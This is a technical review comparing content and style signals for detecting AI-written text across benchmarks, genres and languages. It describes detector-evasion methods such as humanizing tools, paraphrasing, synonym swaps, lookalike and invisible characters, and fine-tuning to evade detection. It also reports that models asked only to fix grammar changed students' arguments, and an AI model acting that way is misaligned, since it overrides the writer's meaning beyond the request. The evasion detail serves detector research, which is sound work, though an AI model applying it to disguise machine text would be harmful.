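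In a small experiment with StyleDetect, Rivera Soto and colleagues used one model's texts as the reference for detecting another's, which gives some idea of how well references work as they age. Mistral-Nemo is about nine months older than Qwen3-14B, but with its texts as the reference, StyleDetect still scored 0.88 on Qwen3-14B's writing, compared with 0.92 using Qwen3-14B's own texts (counting only false positive rates up to 1%). The score fell slightly more when the newer model's texts were used to detect the older model's, from 0.81 to 0.76, so the loss may have little to do with age. But nine months is a short time, and both are fairly small open models. A harder test would use references from 2023 to detect text from the leading chatbots of 2026.

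## Which signal is more accurate on fully AI-written and AI-polished text

A style vector, a plain restatement and a list of answers about the plot are all computed from the text by a program, which limits how accurate any of them can be.

### The limit from information theory

The best possible detector of the full text can't do worse than the best possible detector of a simplified rewrite, as long as both are tested on texts from the same distribution. Anyone who has the original text can make the same kind of rewrite and run the second detector on it. This is an example of the data processing inequality, which means that processing can discard information about where data came from but can't add any. The rewriting model may draw on a great deal of general knowledge, but its only information about the author of a given text comes from that text.

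One way to write the limit uses D, the largest gap that any detector can achieve between its true positive rate and its false positive rate:

D(rewritten texts) ≤ D(original texts)

An invented example shows why. Suppose human and AI texts divide up as follows:

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ideas, stock wording | 10% | 60% |
| Generic ideas, individual wording | 30% | 10% |
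| Specific ideas, stock wording | 10% | 20% |
| Specific ideas, individual wording | 50% | 10% |

The best detector of the full text flags both rows with stock wording. It catches 80% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, a gap of 60 points. A rewrite that removes all differences in wording merges the rows in pairs. The best detector then flags the texts with generic ideas, which make up 70% of the AI texts and 40% of the human ones, a gap of 30 points. Merging rows can average out differences between the columns but can't create new ones.

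The same limit applies to a signal that keeps only the wording. The full text is therefore at least as informative as either signal, but this doesn't show whether content or style is better.

In practice, a content score can still beat a detector that uses the full text, for two reasons. First, existing detectors are far from the best possible. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, reduces a text to a single number, and the same calculation on a rewrite may happen to give a more useful number. Second, the wording of the texts can change after the detector is built or calibrated, and then the guarantee no longer applies. This matters most when people reword texts to hide their origin. When a content score does better on undisguised text, it is mostly because the full-text detector fails to use some of the information in the text.

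### Three tasks on the same texts

Bao and colleagues tested their content score on HART, a benchmark they built with equal numbers of texts from all four kinds of authorship. The human texts were student essays, news articles, introductions to computer-science papers and stories from an online writing forum. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the AI versions. To make polished texts, a model either improved the language of a human text or rearranged its sentences and paragraphs. To make humanized texts, the researchers used prompts, commercial tools and five human editors.

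The three levels of strictness became three detection tasks. The table gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on the English texts.

| Task | Texts to flag | Original text | Content alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | AI throughout | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.876 |
| Level 2 | AI throughout, humanized | 0.711 | 0.798 | 0.855 |
| Level 1 | AI throughout, humanized, polished | 0.778 | 0.730 | 0.843 |

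(The abstract gives 0.705 and 0.849 for level 2, where the table in the paper has 0.711 and 0.855. The improvement is 0.144 either way.)

Detection using the original text was more accurate than detection using content alone at levels 1 and 3, but less accurate at level 2. Using both was most accurate at all three levels. However, the scores for the original text reflect content as well as style.

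The task definitions also explain part of the pattern. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each pairing of a kind to flag with a kind to pass. At level 3, a perfect content score would always rank fully AI text above human and polished text, but would tie it with humanized text, which also has AI content. Its AUROC would be (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83. Passing humanized text therefore penalises a content score by design, but a perfect wording score would also get 0.83, because it would tie fully AI text with polished text instead.

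At level 1, a perfect content score and a perfect wording score would also both get 0.83. At level 2, a perfect content score would get 1, but a perfect wording score would get only 0.5 because it would rank every polished text above every humanized one. Content therefore does better at level 2 partly because the task favors it.

This analysis assumes that the negatives at level 3, the texts a detector should not flag, include humanized text. Bao and colleagues say only that level 3 targets fully AI text and do not list the negatives, but their results support the assumption. If level 3 compared fully AI text with unaided human text alone, the content score's AUROC would rise from 0.738 on that comparison to 0.798 at level 2, which adds humanized and polished texts. There is no obvious reason why adding disguised and mixed texts would make the task easier.

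None of the tasks directly compares unaided human text with fully AI text, which would be the cleanest test, but the three AUROCs allow a rough estimate. If the scores of each kind of text follow bell curves of equal width, the only unknowns are the three distances between the four averages, which can be fitted to the three AUROCs. The fit gives an AUROC of about 0.93 for the original text and 0.84 for content alone. Equal widths are a simplification, since humanizing probably spreads scores out. When nobody has disguised the text, the original is still the more accurate signal in both the estimate and the level 3 results.

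AUROC also overstates how well the content score works when false positives must be rare. With Fast-DetectGPT at a false positive rate of 5%, scoring content alone caught 42% of the texts that it should have flagged at level 2. Scoring the original text caught 47%, despite a lower AUROC, and using both scores caught 59%. With Binoculars, adding content raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.848 but lowered the share caught from 44% to 32%, so a school that must avoid false accusations would have been better off using Binoculars alone.

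Perrone and Romano made the clean comparison but did not include a content score. On text written directly by four small open models, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 and Binoculars 0.983. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 91.2% and 93.5% of the AI texts, respectively. The four models generated text at a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens excluded, which makes text easier to detect. HART used temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2 and often added a penalty for repeating words. Bao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made AI text look more human.

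### Plot questions, style questions and plain word counts

The studies of stories and company blogs compare structure with style more directly, because one model answered both kinds of questions about the same texts. The table shows macro-F1 for telling human texts from AI texts, with the number of questions in brackets.

| What the classifier used | Stories | Company blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Structural questions | 0.932 (257) | 0.970 (176) |
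| Style questions | 0.858 (39) | 0.881 (27) |
| All questions | 0.960 (304) | 0.980 (203) |
| The words themselves, after training | 0.997–0.999 | 0.993–1.000 |
| Binoculars, without training | 0.559 | 0.782 |

(For the blogs, Madler replaced the usual Binoculars models with two much smaller ones.)

Structure is seven to nine points more accurate than style here, and Madler reports a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 13.2 points for the gap. Madler had predicted that style would be more accurate, reasoning that companies write in a distinctive brand voice.

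However, structure had over six times as many questions as style in both studies. Russell and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group of structural questions separately. The best group, about characters, scored 0.802, below the 0.858 for style. Even the 30 core structural features, chosen because they were informative, scored only 0.848. In fiction, then, style was the strongest single group, and structure scored higher overall because it combined many weaker groups.

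In the blogs, by contrast, nine structural features scored 0.901, compared with 0.881 for all 27 style questions. Madler picked those nine for how well they separated human from AI posts, which favours them somewhat, but structure's advantage in blogs can't be due entirely to the number of questions.

A bigger problem is that a few dozen multiple-choice questions measure style crudely. One of the word-based classifiers for stories used 144 simple measurements, including sentence lengths, punctuation rates and the frequencies of 100 function words such as "the" and "of", and scored 0.998. Some of its measurements, such as the amount of dialogue, overlap with structure, but function words and punctuation reveal little about a plot. ModernBERT, a small language model used as another classifier, read at most the first 512 tokens of each story and scored 0.999. Working directly from the wording,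 both classifiers identified AI text better than all 304 questions together.

This ordering fits the information limit, since the questions summarize the text. But the limit guarantees little about how well any particular detector performs. Binoculars also used the text itself, yet on stories its macro-F1 matched that of a classifier using only the word count. Russell and colleagues describe their text-based baselines as an upper bound on detection from the raw text. A well-trained classifier can approximate that bound, but Binoculars clearly did not.

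The near-perfect scores need some caution because the human and AI texts came from different sources. The human stories came from scanned or converted books and the human posts from archived web pages, while the AI texts came straight from the models. Madler acknowledges that part of the word-based result comes from formatting. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports an extreme case, in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents where no source supplied both human and machine texts. A baseline given only the source of each document reached a median AUROC of 1. A classifier that learns to recognise the source of a text will therefore appear to be an excellent detector until it is tested on text from other sources.

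A classifier with a high macro-F1 score can also wrongly flag many human texts as AI. Madler's structural classifier made 29 errors on 1,740 test posts. It labeled nine AI posts as human and 20 of the 290 human posts as AI, a false positive rate of 6.9%. Nearly all the human posts ranked above the AI ones, so a stricter threshold would probably remove most of these errors. The published scores imply that the structural classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of the human stories and the style classifier about 20%.

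Madler also compared which posts the two classifiers got wrong. The style classifier made 101 errors on 1,740 posts and the other classifier made 29, but they shared only nine. Madler calls the two sets of errors nearly disjoint and takes this as evidence of two different signals. If the errors were unrelated, however, we would expect only about 1.7 shared errors (29 × 101/1,740). The classifiers fail on the same posts more often than chance predicts, so the signals are not independent, though they differ enough to be worth combining.

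### Wording when the content is similar

Short texts leave little room for structure. Rivera Soto and colleagues used two sets of models to measure detectors' AUROC on Reddit comments before applying any attacks.

| Detector | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SemDetect | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.79 |

StyleDetect and SemDetect used the same 100 examples, but SemDetect was hardly better than the two detectors that used none. SemDetect's meaning vectors are a weak test of content, but the table shows that on short, undisguised texts, a style signal can be very accurate when average surprise is not.

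The audit by Jabarian and Imas is stronger evidence for wording, because their AI texts followed the substance and argument of the human ones. They tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from each of four models. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged no passages from novels, résumés or blogs, and at most 0.75% of those in any other genre. It missed at most 1% of the AI passages for each combination of model and genre, except restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it missed 2%. If the content was similar, Pangram must have told the texts apart mostly by their wording.

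Two limitations weaken that conclusion a little. A model that rewrites a review may lose or invent details even when told to mirror its substance, so some differences in content probably remained. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested on. For Pangram, those thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. But they found that fixed thresholds also gave error rates of essentially zero on medium and long passages, so the choice of threshold matters mainly for short ones.

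Other detectors did much worse on the same texts. GPTZero missed up to 7% of AI passages in some categories. RoBERTa, an older open classifier, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on genre. The gap in accuracy between good and bad full-text detectors was much larger than any gap between content and style in the studies of stories and blogs.

### Human drafts that AI has polished

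When AI polishes a human-written draft, the content should still look human, but the wording should look like AI. The two signals should therefore disagree, and both can be right. A teacher who forbids AI assistance needs the wording signal to flag the essay, while an editor who allows language polishing needs the content signal to clear it.

Detectors that read the original text often miss AI polishing. Perrone and Romano had their four models rewrite 1,800 human texts, telling them to keep every fact and change the wording where possible. The models also rewrote their own texts under a similar instruction. The table shows the share of texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

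| Detector | Written by AI | AI text rewritten by the same AI | Human text rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

A model produced the final wording in all three columns, yet the detectors missed most of the texts that began as human writing. They may have been responding to human ideas, but the rewrites also kept many of the human author's words. On average, 46% of the distinct words across the original and the rewrite appeared in both. Names, technical terms and surviving phrases may have made the rewrites less predictable, regardless of their ideas.

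Perrone and Romano add that the models changed human texts much more than their own, with an edit distance of 0.60 versus 0.35. The origin of the content and the amount of rewriting therefore varied together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. But heavier rewriting should have made the human texts look more machine-written, so it doesn't readily explain why the detectors missed them.

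Detectors designed for polished drafts are better at detecting them. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC on text polished by GPT-3.5 to 0.95 by training a scoring model to prefer machine phrasing. Polishing can therefore leave detectable traces even when Fast-DetectGPT misses them.

The bell-curve estimate from HART suggests that polishing makes human content look slightly more AI-generated. The estimated AUROC for separating polished from unaided human texts is about 0.73 using the original text and 0.56 using content alone, where 0.5 would mean that polishing had no effect. The effect on content may arise because the plain restatement kept traces of machine phrasing, or because polishing changed the ideas.

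There is good evidence that AI editing changes ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They compared the meaning vectors of the essays before and after each revision.

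The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models moved the essays much further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. Requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections still produced large shifts.

One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's doubt about the technology into a recommendation to introduce it well.

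Wording also affects meaning vectors, so some of the measured shift may be stylistic, though examples like the one about America don't depend on vectors. The models were given the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, and their edits may reflect those comments despite the instruction to fix only grammar. But the students had the same comments and changed their essays less.

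In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among those who used it heavily, the number of essays that took no side was nearly 70% higher. Participants chose how much to use it, so people with weak opinions may simply have relied on it more.

AI polishing can change a text's content as well as its wording. A light edit may change little besides the wording, but a model can also replace a conclusion or remove a personal example while keeping the topic and most of the facts. A content score that rates such a text as partly machine-like may be correct, even though it will count as an error on a benchmark that labels the content human.

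### Variation by genre and language

The table compares the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on the original text and on content alone, for each kind of writing in HART.

| Texts | Level 3: original | Level 3: content | Level 2: original | Level 2: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.883 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.778 |
| Paper introductions | 0.877 | 0.787 | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| Stories | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.692 | 0.819 |
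| English news | 0.855 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| Chinese news | 0.866 | 0.712 | 0.836 | 0.778 |
| French news | 0.866 | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Spanish news | 0.831 | 0.716 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Arabic news | 0.587 | 0.566 | 0.466 | 0.610 |

At level 3, the original text did better in every row. At level 2, where the task favours content, content did better everywhere except in Chinese news. Simple log-rank scored even higher on Chinese news, at 0.877, but only 0.413 on English news. Perhaps the humanizing methods disguised Chinese text less well.

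Adding content to the original score lowered the AUROC on Chinese news from 0.866 to 0.846 at level 3 and from 0.836 to 0.830 at level 2. Among the English texts, content helped least with student essays. At level 3, adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.883 to 0.864. At level 2, using both gave 0.785, barely more than content alone, compared with 0.915 for paper introductions. Content may help less with essays because students answering a set question have less freedom in what they say than researchers introducing their own work.

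The poor results in Arabic probably come from the scoring model. Both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars used versions of Falcon, an open model. When Bao and colleagues used probabilities from GPT-3.5 instead, the level 3 AUROC on the original Arabic texts rose to 0.795. A content score has the same weakness, because the scoring model also has to score the restatement.

RAID covers more genres, though it includes altered texts as well as undisguised ones. With Binoculars, content alone did better than the original text on news, books and Wikipedia articles, but worse on abstracts, Reddit posts, recipes, poetry and reviews. The differences were modest, ranging from a gain on books (0.888 against 0.850) to a loss on reviews (0.762 against 0.812). Bao and colleagues suggest that part of the meaning of poems, reviews and Reddit posts lies in their wording, so a rewrite loses it. That doesn't explain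 the result for recipes, but a pancake recipe has much the same ingredients and steps whoever writes it, which may leave a content score with little to measure. Using both scores did better than using either one alone in all eight genres.

Structural questions remained accurate across subjects within a genre. On stories, macro-F1 ranged from 0.900 for mysteries to 0.962 for historical fiction, and on blogs it ranged from 0.948 to 1 across industries. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between subjects.

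Differences between genres may partly reflect the instructions that produced the texts. Kirichenko had the same models do the same tasks under different instructions, some of which told the models to avoid typical signs of AI writing. When the instructions changed, three measures of how machine-like a text is gave lower scores and a fourth gave higher ones. If instructions alone can shift scores, a benchmark that words its news prompt differently from its story prompt may find a difference that has little to do with genre.

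### People writing in a second language

On texts by non-native writers, scoring content raised the AUROC of Binoculars only from 0.497 to 0.521. At a threshold chosen on RAID, F1 rose from 49% to 55%. Bao and colleagues conclude that scoring content reduces bias against non-native writers.

The numbers don't support a claim that strong. When a detector ranks texts almost at random, a rise in F1 may only mean that the old threshold suited one score better than the other. To measure bias, researchers would need to compare how often the detector wrongly flags native and non-native writers at the same threshold. Bao and colleagues report neither rate, so non-native students have little reason to expect fairer treatment from the content score than from Binoculars.

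## Which signal lasts when the wording is changed

Content may be a weaker signal than style on undisguised text but more useful after someone rewords it. A formal argument for this follows from the formula T = C ∘ E, although Bao and colleagues don't state it as a theorem.

### The worst-case argument

Suppose people can reword an AI text however they like but can't change its content, and a detector can measure that content exactly. If the detector uses only content, it will give the same verdict on every reworded version. The largest possible gap between its true and false positive rates is D(content), in the notation of the information limit.

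No other detector can guarantee a larger gap. Someone with complete freedom over the wording could give each AI text the wording that a person would have used for the same ideas. The wording would then provide no evidence about the author beyond what the ideas already provide. Therefore

D(worst case) = D(content)

The table applies this to the earlier invented example for the information limit. In the last column, the AI texts keep their ideas but have human wording. People in this example use stock wording in a quarter of their texts with generic ideas and a sixth of those with specific ideas, so the reworded AI texts use it at the same rates.

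| Kind of text | Human | AI, undisguised | AI, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic ideas, stock wording | 10% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Generic ideas, individual wording | 30% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Specific ideas, stock wording | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Specific ideas, individual wording | 50% | 10% | 25% |

On undisguised text, a detector that flags stock wording has a 60-point gap between the share of AI texts it catches and the share of human texts it wrongly flags. After the rewording, it catches 22.5% and wrongly flags 20%, so it is nearly useless. A detector that flags generic ideas catches 70% and wrongly flags 40%, both before and after the rewording. Its 30-point gap is the largest that any detector can guarantee here.

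If human and AI content were alike, the guaranteed gap would be zero. The argument also covers only the worst case. Real rewording may not fully match human wording, so style would remain useful, or it may change the ideas along with the words. No existing detector measures content exactly.

### Humanized text

Bao and colleagues built Humanize-16K to test detectors on humanized text. It has 8,000 human texts, 4,000 AI texts and 4,000 humanized AI texts, divided equally among student essays, introductions to scientific papers, stories and news. Six models wrote the AI texts. Of the humanized texts, five people edited 250 and commercial tools reworded 765. Language models appear to have humanized the rest, about three quarters. Half of the collection is for calibration and half for testing.

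The table shows the results on undisguised AI texts, humanized ones, and both combined. The last three columns give the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC, undisguised | AUROC, humanized | AUROC, both | Caught, undisguised | Caught, humanized | Caught, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 0.770 | 81% | 31% | 55% |
| Style-tuned curvature | 0.962 | 0.821 | 0.891 | 85% | 34% | 59% |
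| Raidar | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.880 | 77% | 41% | 19% |
| *Triospect* with Fast-DetectGPT | 0.960 | 0.850 | 0.901 | 84% | 44% | 63% |
| *Triospect* with style-tuned curvature | 0.968 | 0.879 | 0.925 | 85% | 41% | 59% |

Adding the scores of the rewritten texts recovers most of what Fast-DetectGPT loses. Nearly all of that gain comes from the content score, since the third score adds only 0.003 to the AUROC on the full set. But even *Triospect* misses 56% of the humanized texts when its false positive rate is limited to 1%.

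Style does better here than the worst-case argument suggests. On humanized text, the style-tuned curvature of Chen and colleagues, which comes from a scoring model trained to prefer machine phrasing, has an AUROC only 0.029 below that of *Triospect*. Raidar has the highest AUROC after humanizing. It has a model rewrite a text and treats few changes as a sign of AI, so it also depends on the original wording. The version in this test computes 56 measurements from its seven rewrites and gives them to a trained classifier.

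Raidar's lead disappears when the test includes both kinds of AI text. Half of the AI texts in the full set are humanized, so a detector that scores text the same way in every set should have an AUROC on the full set close to the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds separately. For Fast-DetectGPT, that average is 0.770, which matches the reported figure. For Raidar, the average is 0.920 but the reported figure is 0.880, and its catch rate is 19% instead of the expected 59%. Bao and colleagues probably trained Raidar's classifier separately for each set. If so, its AUROC of 0.911 on humanized text depends on training against humanized text alone. The full set is the more realistic test because a teacher doesn't know in advance which essays a student has humanized.

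Fast-DetectGPT did worst on the output of commercial tools and remained accurate on texts that people had edited. The editors had to change more than half of each text, but they were not trying to evade a detector, so their edits show little about what a determined writer could do.

The effect of humanizing on the content score alone has to be estimated, because the published tables combine that score with others or mix several kinds of text. A bell-curve fit to the HART results gives an AUROC of about 0.93 before humanizing and 0.67 after when the text itself is scored, and 0.84 and 0.79 when only its content is scored. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, measured Fast-DetectGPT directly on the same benchmark and found 0.91 and 0.62, so the fit's values for the text are slightly high but about right. If it is also about right for content, humanizing lowers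 the content score's AUROC by only 0.05. The content score would then be less accurate than the text score before humanizing but more accurate after, as the case for content predicts.

The same measurements show that humanizing often overshoots human wording. Tang and colleagues compared humanized AI texts with unaided human ones by average log probability, and the human text was more predictable in about 65% of pairs. Undisguised AI text, by contrast, is usually more predictable than human text. A detector that flags only highly predictable text will miss humanized texts, but another detector could flag them for being unusually unpredictable, so in practice humanizing doesn't reach the worst case.

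### RAID and the failure on synonyms

RAID is a benchmark of text from 11 models in eight kinds of writing, with 11 deliberate alterations ranging from paraphrases to changes in individual characters. On a sample of 4,000 texts, Bao and colleagues found that *Triospect* raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.800 to 0.891 and the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 39% to 61%.

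In the 2025 experiments by Bao and colleagues, content alone performed worse on this benchmark than Binoculars did on the original text. Its AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.807 for Binoculars. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 46% of the AI texts, while Binoculars detected 58%. Only the combination did better than Binoculars, with an AUROC of 0.886 and a detection rate of 68%.

Some of *Triospect*'s improvement may come from its rewriting model correcting odd characters rather than from the ideas in the text. Content alone beat Binoculars on texts with invisible spaces or lookalike letters, but a language model that restates such a text will presumably use ordinary characters. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced odd characters before running a trained detector. The share of texts caught rose from 11% to 97% for lookalike letters and from 1% to 97% for invisible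 spaces, with no gain on the other types of text in RAID. A zero-shot detector showed the same pattern.

Mady and colleagues' detector also performs far better on RAID than any method that scores content. On the benchmark's hidden test set, it had an AUROC of 0.996 and caught 96.6% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. It classifies the whole text without separating ideas from wording. However, about a third of its 1.55 million training texts came from RAID and included the same kinds of alteration. Adding paraphrases to the training data did not help. *Triospect*, by contrast, needs only a few dozen calibration texts. Developers can train a detector to handle alterations they expect and have enough examples of, so the worst-case argument matters more for rewording that nobody has anticipated.

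Swapping words for synonyms should be an easy test for a content score, because the ideas hardly change. Yet *Triospect* did slightly worse than its baseline on this alteration:

| Detector | AI texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 108 | 0 | 108 |
| *Triospect* | 99 | 19 | 118 |

*Triospect* caught nine more AI texts but wrongly flagged 19 human ones, which is a bad tradeoff for a school. Bao and colleagues point out that the three scores rise and fall together more on these texts than on others, so the rewrites add little new information. They suggest that synonyms change the expression too little to produce useful differences, and that the rewriting may add noise.

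That explanation is incomplete, because the synonyms made Binoculars miss 108 AI texts. If the content score reflected only ideas, the substitution should have barely changed it, and it should have helped catch many of those texts. More likely, the unusual words survive in the restatement. If a tool replaces "tag" with "label" and "grateful" with "beholden", a model asked to simplify the puppy story might well keep both replacements. The restatement would then contain the same surprising words as the altered text, and its score would fall for the same reason.

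### Plot and argument after rewording

Russell and colleagues tested their structural features on 278 Gemini stories after Gemini had edited them to replace clichés, redundant explanations and other habits that professional writers associate with AI prose. The structural classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.939. They conclude that narrative choices are largely independent of such surface habits. They don't report how a classifier using only style questions did on the edited stories, so the test can't show whether structure lasts longer than style.

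Madler made that comparison by having each of the five models reword its own blog posts in the test set, 1,450 in total. The rewording was meant to keep every claim, fact and link, and an automated check found that 98.2% of the posts kept all their claims.

| What the classifier used | Original posts | Reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Structural questions | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Style questions | 0.881 | 0.871 |
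| All questions | 0.980 | 0.973 |

When the posts were reworded, the structural classifier lost 0.009 and the style classifier lost 0.010. These losses are nearly equal, although Madler writes that the style features lost ground "as expected". The structural classifier is still the more accurate of the two, but the experiment provides no evidence that rewording increases its advantage.

Perhaps the rewording was too light to test either signal. Madler calls it substantial because 73% of the 13-word sequences in a typical post no longer appeared word for word. But a single changed word breaks every 13-word sequence that contains it. If the changes fell at random, altering about one word in ten would be enough:

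0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

so only a quarter of the sequences would survive. The models edited whole phrases instead of scattered words, so they probably changed more than a tenth of the text, though the 73% figure alone can't show how much more. In a check of 20 posts, 16.0% of the answers to the questions changed after rewording, but 10.9% also changed when the same model scored the same text twice.

After the rewording, the structural classifier missed only 18 of 1,450 posts, up from nine, and the errors were spread across all five models. Madler did not test commercial humanizing tools, and the published comparison leaves out the word-based classifiers that had near-perfect scores on the original posts. Because those classifiers are the strongest competitors to the structural approach, their scores on the reworded posts would be more informative than the scores from the 27 multiple-choice questions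 about style.

The models were also rewording their own work, which tends to be an easy case for detectors, as Perrone and Romano showed. A fair test of structure would use the humanized texts that reduced Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.627, though many are only a few hundred words long and have little plot or argument to measure.

### Style after attempts to evade detection

Style vectors held up much better than one would expect from the worst-case argument. In the evasion tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, StyleDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.95, only slightly below its scores on undisguised comments. SemDetect, which uses meaning vectors, averaged 0.73. That was no lower than its scores on undisguised comments, but those were already much weaker than StyleDetect's.

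Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.66 and Binoculars 0.70, but neither had been very accurate before the attacks. Fast-DetectGPT ranked most pairs in the wrong order only when developers had trained the model specifically to evade it.

StyleDetect scored lowest, at 0.87, when a program had rewritten the comments in another writing style. Binoculars scored higher on these rewritten comments (0.92) than on the undisguised ones (0.79). The rewriting removed some of the model's usual style but left other traces that made the text easier to detect by its probabilities. An attack may therefore have to evade two different wording signals, and a change that weakens the first can strengthen the second.

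StyleDetect had 100 reference texts from the original model, so the averages don't show how well it would work for a teacher who has one suspicious essay and no idea which chatbot wrote it. The test used short Reddit comments and fairly small models. Other attacks can defeat style detection on single texts, though accuracy recovers when a detector can examine several documents from the same source.

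Russell and colleagues cite a study of creative writing in which extra training to imitate human prose reduced the share of AI texts that a detector caught from 97% to 3%. The training may also have changed the content, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone. But a detector that depends on an AI's usual style has no guarantee that the style will last.

### A whole-text score that follows the draft

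A detector can trace a draft's origin without trying to isolate its content. Tang and colleagues leave the text unchanged and score each token twice with the same model, first with all the preceding text as context and then with only the token just before it. Their method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), measures how much the earlier text helps the model predict what comes next.

Take the puppy story at the words "read the tag on its collar". Suppose the model gives "collar" a probability of 0.4 after the full story so far, but only 0.001 after "its" alone. The earlier context has raised its log probability by log(0.4 / 0.001), or about 6.0. Many other words would also gain from the context at that point, so CPD subtracts the average gain that the model expects there:

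δ = log (p(x) / q(x)) − Σᵥ p(v) · log (p(v) / q(v))

Here x is the token in the text, p is the model's prediction from the full context, q is its prediction from one token, and v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary. If the expected gain is 5.0, δ is about +1.0 for "collar". CPD adds the δ values over the whole text and divides the sum by the standard deviation expected under the model's own predictions. A high score suggests that an AI wrote the draft.

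Tang and colleagues tested CPD on the English texts in HART. The table gives the AUROC.

| Comparison | CPD | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human and fully AI | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| Unaided human and humanized AI | 0.908 | 0.619 |
| Polished human and fully AI | 0.908 | 0.838 |
| Polished human and humanized AI | 0.767 | 0.453 |
| All texts, grouped by who wrote the draft | 0.892 | 0.704 |
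| All texts, grouped by final wording | 0.655 | 0.760 |

CPD is better at identifying who wrote the draft, and Fast-DetectGPT is better at identifying who produced the final wording. The fifth row uses the middle rule, which allows polished text but not humanized text. On the same task, Bao and colleagues reached 0.855 by combining the original text with a restatement. CPD scores higher and needs no rewriting model or calibration texts, although the two results come from separate studies.

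This seems to favour content, since polishing and humanizing are supposed to preserve the draft's content. But CPD doesn't measure ideas separately, and Tang and colleagues don't claim it does. Reworded drafts also keep names, technical terms and much of their sentence order, and any of these could affect how much the earlier text helps predict each word.

Further tests suggest that CPD responds to more than content. When a model polished 6,000 AI drafts from another benchmark, the share CPD caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 66% to 45%. If polishing leaves the content unchanged, a score based only on content should have stayed the same. When a model expanded the drafts instead, CPD caught 99.9% of them. Expansion adds machine-written ideas and sentences and makes the text longer, so this result doesn't separate content from style.

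Human drafts edited by AI are also hard to classify. As AI editing became heavier, CPD's AUROC for telling 936 human drafts from fully AI texts fell from 0.935 to 0.777. At the heaviest level, all seven other detectors did worse than guessing. An editor who allows polishing also has to set the threshold high enough to pass polished human work. On HART, this higher threshold reduced the share of humanized texts that CPD caught from 74% to 45%.

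However, Fast-DetectGPT did better than CPD on drafts that people had rewritten, catching 80% of them to CPD's 69% at a 5% false positive rate. This agrees with the finding on Humanize-16K that Fast-DetectGPT stayed fairly accurate on text that people had edited.

### Changes to the content itself

The worst-case argument assumes that content stays fixed, but a model or a person could change it too. In 2025, Bao and colleagues conjectured, without testing it, that changing the content would be much harder than changing the wording, partly because models lacked the necessary understanding of the world.

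Their later results give some reason for doubt. On Humanize-16K, the AUROC of *Triospect* was 0.878 to 0.888 for texts from four of the six models, but 0.850 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.810 for GPT-4o. Fast-DetectGPT reached only 0.490 on GPT-4o's texts, so scoring content still helped a great deal. But the models whose texts were hardest to detect were among the strongest in the test. If that pattern continues, restating a text and measuring its probabilities will become less useful as models improve.

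Structural features have so far held up on newer models. Russell and colleagues and Madler both tested them on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models can presumably write a story with subplots or a blog post that doesn't restate its thesis at the end, but they do so less often than people when given only a short premise or brief. The evidence for a difference in content is therefore mostly about the models' habits, which are easier to change than a lack of understanding.

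How easily the plots of AI-generated stories can be changed is an open question. D K and Hatzel's instructions to vary the stories had little effect on the plots, which is some evidence that they are hard to change. Russell and colleagues argue that changing a plot takes a major rewrite, while an editor can fix a cliché in place. That is plausible for an existing story but applies less to a new one, because a model can plan a different plot before it writes anything. Neither study tested models that had been given different plans.

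A student might also plan the essay, choosing the argument about the cost of school blazers, the evidence and the order, and ask a model only for the prose. The essay would have human content and AI wording, much like a polished draft. A content score that let it pass would be correct under the middle rule. A teacher who allows no AI help would have to rely on wording, because the content would give no grounds for suspicion.

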